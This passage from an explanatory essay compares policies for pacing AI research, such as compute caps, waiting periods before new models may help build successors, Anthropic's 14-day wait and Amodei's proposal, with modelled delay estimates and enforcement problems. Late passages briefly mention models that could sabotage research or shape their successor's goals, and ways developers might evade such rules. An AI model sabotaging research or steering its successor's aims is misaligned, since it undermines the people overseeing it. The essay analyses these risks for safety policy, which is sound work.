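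The same post listed several weaknesses. Assessors would have to be accurate about something nobody has measured, and companies would press them to find low risks. A hostile government could use their judgements against a company it disliked, whereas a percentage cap treats all companies alike. The assessments would also cover the near future, so companies might get too little credit for long-term safety research. Gaining time early could be valuable if companies can't yet stop others from stealing or distilling their models, because there would be less to take.

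By the end of November the group was arguing against relying on risk-based limits for now. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticised a common version that requires a company to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before using it, and to halt development if it can't. He compared this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, because the brakes may work more slowly than expected even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is. A rule about individual models would also miss other dangers, such as the theft of a company's algorithms.

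Westover's second, more serious objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let development continue, and he expects them to approve dangerous models. Companies could then carry on as before with official approval.

According to Lifland, Anthropic's Dario Amodei instead favours blocking the training or use of models that reach certain levels of ability unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland prefers caps on research computing, but also supports giving the government the power to block internal training and use. He accepts that this would involve contested judgements about risk, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh those risks in the public interest.

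The case for a cap is stronger for 2027, because companies could now build the tools auditors need to count chips, while nobody yet has a reliable way to quantify the risk from an unfinished model. But a constant cap becomes much less effective as computing grows, so a takeoff lasting several years would need a tighter cap or another kind of limit. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean, writing under the forum names elifland and romeo, judged caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would prefer to use both, because a cap slows research at once and a waiting period has more lasting benefits. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, would rather block internal use than move computing away from research.

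## Waiting periods before a new model may be used for research

Under a waiting period, a developer can train and test a new model as usual, but until a set time has passed, its staff and research agents must build the next one with older tools. They keep their chips during the wait. A compute cap takes away most of the researchers' chips but lets them use the newest model. A freeze permanently bars researchers from using any model above a fixed level of capability.

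Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo, allow two interpretations of a waiting period of, say, six months. Researchers could use only models that are at least six months old, or they could use any model no more capable than the best one the company had six months ago. The second rule is less restrictive because a company could train a new model that matches its best model from six months ago but needs less compute to run. It could use that model immediately and run more research agents on the same chips.

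Either kind of rule can cover internal use alone or, in the version Lifland and Dean call "uniform", release as well. If a rule covers only internal use, the company can sell the model immediately and keep the revenue and customer data. Under a uniform rule, it loses a few months of both, and rivals wait longer for a model to copy. The direct effect on the company's research is the same either way, because customers' access doesn't change how old its researchers' models are.

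In August the AI Futures Project suggested a nine-month wait. It also mentioned a freeze and a complete ban on using AI for AI research. It thought one country could sustain a freeze alone only if the permitted level was fairly high.

### The toy case with a delay

In the toy case, research input is R = C × S^s, so it rises with the level of the software, S. With a wait of τ months, the agents doing the research run on the software of τ months ago. If software has been doubling every T months, that older level is

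*S × 2^(−τ/T)*

Only R depends on the older value. The term S^(−β), which represents how hard new ideas are to find, still depends on the current level because the developer has already used up the easy ideas. With s = 1, growth therefore falls to 2^(−λτ/T) of its unrestricted rate. If λ is 0.6, a three-month wait slows progress by about 19% when software doubles every six months and by about 71% when it doubles every month. If s is only 0.5, because agents spend much of their time waiting for experiments, the slowdowns are about 10% and 46%.

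| Software doubles every | Speed lost to a 14-day wait | Speed lost to a 3-month wait | Speed lost to a 9-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2% | 10% | 27% |
| 6 months | 3% | 19% | 46% |
| 3 months | 6% | 34% | 71% |
| 1 month | 17% | 71% | 98% |

When progress is slow, a three-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one, but when software doubles monthly, it is three doublings behind and research input falls to an eighth. The AI Futures Project considers this a political advantage as well as a technical one. People who doubt that AI research will ever speed up much have little reason to oppose a wait, since they would expect it to have almost no effect on research.

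The table gives the loss on the day the wait takes effect. The loss then shrinks, because slower progress leaves a three-month-old model fewer doublings behind and so less of a handicap. If software would otherwise double every month, it settles at a doubling about every 1.9 months, and the loss falls from 71% to 48%. If it would otherwise double every six months, it settles at a doubling every 7.1 months, a loss of 16%.

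A three-month wait adds roughly one month to each doubling. The added time is nearly the same whether the doubling would otherwise have taken a month or a year, so the wait slows a fast takeoff by a much larger proportion. But the total delay in reaching a given capability depends mostly on how many doublings away it is.

A freeze instead holds the S in research input constant. Without new chips, each doubling of software then takes 1.4 times as long as the one before, so progress keeps slowing. If research chips grow 2.8-fold a year, as in the earlier examples, the doubling time settles at about 6.7 months, close to the starting pace in the toy case. A freeze could therefore leave today's speed almost unchanged and still prevent the acceleration, as long as the developer can't get around it.

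Both policies create a backlog of progress that would be released if a government lifted them. Suppose the productivity of AI software doubles every three months and researchers must wait nine months to use a new model. Their tools would then be one-eighth as productive as the lab's best, and research would speed up about 3.5-fold on the day the rule ended.

### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's 14 days

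*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, lists a waiting period among five principles for American legislation. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treats recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models, as a spectrum. At the mundane end, companies have for years used models to write data-filtering code and make the arithmetic on their chips more efficient. At the far end, a model would build its successor without human help or understanding, and that successor would build another. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should let it.

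His rule draws the line between these extremes by the model's age, so a legislature needn't define which kinds of automation are too much. A frontier model with significantly greater capabilities couldn't help improve future frontier models for its first 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend that period substantially. Staff could still use an older model for the mundane work.

Amodei rejects a full halt as infeasible, and as undesirable because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI before democracies do. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to seek a deal with China, and resume slowly only if the talks failed. He still supports Amodei's waiting period, though he would make it longer, as well as the proposals for mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and outside evaluators with roughly an employee's access.

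Anthropic has adopted a short waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. It is already longer than February's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview, although that review covered all internal use, not just capability research.

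The company announced two other steps on the same day. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). It also delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks, to January, a delay Amodei called "very substantial" (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026).

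The release pause widens the gap between internal and public access to new models, while the 14-day wait before researchers can use them narrows it. Unless the pause is very short, the net effect will be a wider gap, which *Beware delaying public deployment* argued against.

### How many weeks a wait buys

Lifland ran both waiting periods and the pretraining delay through the current version of the AI Futures Model on 1 December. He assumed that the rule started in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement in a model, an assumption he called generous. He also assumed that the 14-day wait stayed in force throughout takeoff. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Model a day later to estimate when superintelligence would arrive, a later milestone than either of Lifland's.

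| Policy | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | about 2 months for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | not given separately | not given |

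Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and he stressed how uncertain they are. The pattern across them is steadier than the figures themselves. In every row for a wait, the delay is between one and three times the length of the wait, and it is longer for more distant milestones. The toy case shows the same pattern, because each doubling on the way to the milestone adds a fraction of the wait to the delay.

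Gould and Bostock attribute the small totals to research continuing during the 60 days. Researchers use the best model that has already completed its wait, and that model is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei wrote in his first essay on pacing that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. A 60-day wait adds about a third of one year. Extending the trend between Gould and Bostock's two results suggests that adding a full year would take a wait of about seven months, much closer to the AI Futures Project's nine months than to Amodei's opening figure. An extrapolation from two points is only a rough guide, but its direction is right, since doubling a wait produces somewhat less than double the delay.

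The six-week pretraining delay looks tiny beside these figures because it happens once, while a waiting period applies to each new model, and because the company keeps running experiments during the delay. When the pretraining run begins, it uses better algorithms and makes up most of the lost time. Lifland thinks his model slightly understates the delay.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström has been the harshest critic of the 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of full self-improvement and the point at which Anthropic could no longer stop its own AI. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but he now thinks 85 km/h would have been more accurate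 than 50.

His arithmetic favors Anthropic more than the simulations do, because it assumes that nothing useful happens during each 14-day wait. In the simulations the old model keeps working, so the delay is about five weeks. The number of generations is also unknown. He is right that the delay is small, and if anything he overestimates it.

Amodei would like competitors to accept 60 to 90 days but won't impose that on Anthropic without assurance that they will. Häggström also objects to this on moral grounds, holding that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delay unconditionally. Someone who puts the risk much lower, or who expects a less careful company to take the lead, can reject this argument and still think 14 days is too short. Amodei has long argued that good practices spread between companies, partly because recruits tell the firms they turn down why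 they chose Anthropic. Lifland calls the 14 days non-negligible and useful as practice. The practice may be worth more than the delay, because a longer waiting period will depend on procedures no company has yet had to run.

### A clock that starts with a fingerprint

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a waiting period mainly to allow time for testing a model, and treats the slowdown as secondary. Under this proposal, a checkpoint (a copy of a model saved at some stage of its training) may be used inside the company only for safety testing until a set number of days after the developer files the checkpoint's hash with an auditor. The hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It lets the auditor confirm later which model the staff are using without holding a copy.

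The waiting period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Wang expects longer tests to become necessary because some problems take a while to appear, such as those that arise only when many agents work together or when one agent works on a long task.

Fourteen days is short by the standards of outside testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's Code of Practice, under which at least 20 business days are appropriate for most systemic risks, twice the number in a 14-day period. METR got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025 and actively tested it for three of them. A company can gain some time by testing early checkpoints during training, and under Wang's procedure, developers are expected to do this throughout.

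Her rule lets a developer keep training the same model during the wait. She considered blocking that too, but decided against it because developers would then save fewer checkpoints for testing, and better algorithms would pile up unused until the next training run. Allowing continued training limits how much the rule can slow progress, since the model can keep improving and the company only temporarily loses the model's help with code, data and the choice of experiments.

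#### Small changes and near-copies

Any further training changes the weights and therefore the hash. If every change restarted the waiting period, a model that the company retrained each week would never become available for research. If time already served carried over to similar versions, a developer could file a half-trained checkpoint, keep training throughout the waiting period, and then use a far stronger model without waiting. Wang leaves open whether the period should run from the first checkpoint, the final one, or one sufficiently similar to the model that staff end up using.

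Lifland's projections assume the strict end of this range, where every incremental improvement has to wait. A laxer rule would gain less time than the two weeks or two months he projects, possibly much less.

Amodei's threshold of "significantly greater capabilities" has a related weakness. A company could make ten small improvements, none of them significant, and never trigger a wait. Wang closes this gap by comparing new models with the last model to complete its wait, so that small improvements add up. A family of models becomes subject to the rule as soon as any of its checkpoints, at any stage of training, is substantially more capable than that earlier model. A developer that wrongly claimed its model fell below the line would be penalized, and an absolute minimum capability would keep harmless models out of the system.

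She also allows an emergency exception. If a harmful model is already doing damage and the developer has just trained one that could counter it, the auditor may clear that checkpoint for that incident only. The body that sets the rules then confirms or revokes the decision.

### Deciding what counts as AI research

Someone has to judge whether a model's work is helping with AI research, and the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this with some practice. The easy cases include a coding agent that launches a training experiment and a model that writes text for its successor to learn from. A harder case is an engineer using the new model to make the company's chat service run on fewer chips, which is product work but also lets the company run more research agents.

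The job records that Dean and Larsen propose for their compute cap would help verify waiting periods, because an auditor could trace an experiment back to the agent that launched it and check that agent's age. Dean and Larsen suggest using the disclosures they propose for this purpose too.

A wait is simpler to check than a cap because any use of the new model for research is a breach, so nobody has to measure a share of computing. But small breaches probably matter more under a wait. A company that cheats on a cap gains roughly in proportion to the chips it hides. A senior researcher who privately asks the new model which of 50 ideas to try next uses almost no computing and, if the model's judgement is good, gets much of the benefit the rule was supposed to withhold. Logs of large jobs wouldn't show this, so auditors would need the transcripts unless the company denied its research staff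 access to the new model.

Exemptions for safety make a waiting period harder to enforce. The AI Futures Project would ideally let developers use a new model for testing, safety research and monitoring, and would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. Testing is especially hard to exempt because a developer has to let a model do some AI research to find out how good it is at it, and nothing stops the developer from choosing a problem whose answer it wants. Like the group's safety minimum, its alternative relies on publication, allowing developers to use new models only for safety research that they publish.

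A waiting period also has to cover other companies' models. If each developer had to wait only before using its own, Anthropic's and OpenAI's researchers could use each other's newest models on the day of release. The AI Futures Project's version avoids this by allowing AI research to use only models trained at least nine months ago, whoever trained them.

### When the public has the better model

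A waiting period on internal use can reverse the usual order, in which a company's researchers get a new model before its customers do. If a company could sell a model one month after training it but had to wait three months to use it for research, its customers would have a better model than its researchers for two months. The AI Futures Project calls this a "negative internal-public gap" and favors it because society would see a capability before it was used for AI research.

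Whether the order reverses depends on how fast the company releases its models. A 90-day wait from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff got Claude Mythos Preview, would have ended on 25 May, two weeks before the public had anything comparable. Anthropic's 14-day rule would have cut the 15-week head start to 13 weeks.

To remove this dependence on the company's schedule, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) that no model may help build its successor until it has been publicly available for at least 90 days. Under this rule, Fable 5, released on 9 June, could have been used for research from 7 September, 195 days after Anthropic's staff actually got Mythos Preview. In the toy case, with software doubling every six months, a 195-day wait initially slows progress by about 36%. Anthropic would presumably have released the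 model sooner to shorten the wait, which the rule is partly meant to encourage.

Patel expects the gap to widen if nobody intervenes. Releasing a model takes work that isn't needed for the research loop, including building misuse filters and interfaces, making arrangements with cloud companies, and training the model in skills such as slide design. As research speeds up, doing that work sets the leader back further in the race. His rule would require the work before the model could be used for research.

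The obvious objection is that some models are too dangerous to release. Patel replies that a company that can't trust its safeguards with the public has even less reason to trust them in the data centre where the model is building its successor. He compares this to leaving a dog at home with the baby because it is too dangerous for the park. The comparison works for a model with bad aims of its own but is weaker for misuse, because a company can choose its staff but not its customers. A model that would explain how to make a pathogen to anyone who asked is a grave danger if the public can use it, and a much smaller one if only a few hundred engineers can. Under Patel's rule, a company would either have to fix that model before using it for research, which might take far longer than 90 days, or be tempted to release it too soon.

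He does let companies make public models refuse frontier AI research. Otherwise a developer in another country could use the new model to build its own next model while the American company that trained it was still waiting to use it for research.

An ordinary hold on release slows research only through lost revenue and other indirect channels, mostly by very little. Under Patel's rule, a model also couldn't help with research while a government or a cautious company held it back. Anthropic's present pause on general release would then keep its new models out of capability research until 90 days after the pause ended.

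In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton wants a simpler rule that companies may use only publicly released models for their research, with no added 90-day wait. He used METR's data on Anthropic to calculate how far the best internal model was ahead of the best public one on each day from late February to late September. The average gap was about 5 points on the capability index in METR's chart, or 5.4 including the weeks when Fable was off the market.

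Those 5 points give some idea of how much his rule would have slowed Anthropic. The earlier estimates were that each point on Epoch AI's index raises research productivity by between 2% and 9%. If the two indexes are comparable, doing without 5 points would have cut research input by about 10% to 35%, which would slow software progress by about 6% to 23% with λ at 0.6. Brinton accepts that the rule wouldn't slow AI enough by itself. He values it because it would let outsiders see what is happening and wouldn't affect the companies' revenue.

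### Waits compared with caps

The AI Futures Project found in August that a nine-month wait would allow faster progress than its minimum computing shares for customers and safety at low levels of capability, and slower progress at high ones. In the toy case, cutting research's share of computing from 66% to 15% divides research input by 4.4. A wait has the same effect when the old model is just over two doublings behind the new one. This happens with a nine-month wait if software doubles every 4.2 months, and with a three-month wait if it doubles every 1.4 months. If software doubles more slowly than that, the cap on research's share slows research more than the wait does.

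Which pattern is better depends on when in a takeoff the danger is greatest. The group thinks time is most valuable late on. That favours a fixed wait, which has more effect as progress speeds up, whereas a cap has less effect as the developer buys more chips. But the cap is projected to cause more delay in total. Dean and Larsen expect a year from theirs, about three times what Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait.

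A wait also postpones the point when AI could sabotage research or shape its successor's goals, as the AI Futures Project pointed out. Under a cap, the newest and most capable model still does the research, only with fewer chips. This difference is the strongest reason to share Evan Hubinger's preference for blocking internal use. Hubinger has mostly discussed blocking as part of a system in which assessors judge how risky each model is, so a model might be held until an assessor approves it rather than until a set date. Westover's doubts about relying on auditors' judgement would then apply. A fixed wait avoids that judgement, but it holds a safe model as long as a dangerous one.

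Lifland and Dean, who compared the policies without the assessors, would ideally combine the cap with a waiting period. Together the two slow progress less than their separate effects suggest, because under a cap an old model falls behind more slowly. If software would double every month with no restrictions, the 15% cap alone would lengthen the doubling time to about 2.4 months, and a three-month wait alone to about 1.9. Both together would lengthen it to about 3.5 months, compared with 4.7 if the effects were independent.

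They also think the choice is close enough that advocates should push for whichever policy is clearly easier to get. A waiting period burdens developers less, since they keep all their chips and can go on selling their newest models, and Anthropic has already accepted a 14-day wait. An agency with the power Amodei describes could later lengthen the wait without creating a new kind of rule.
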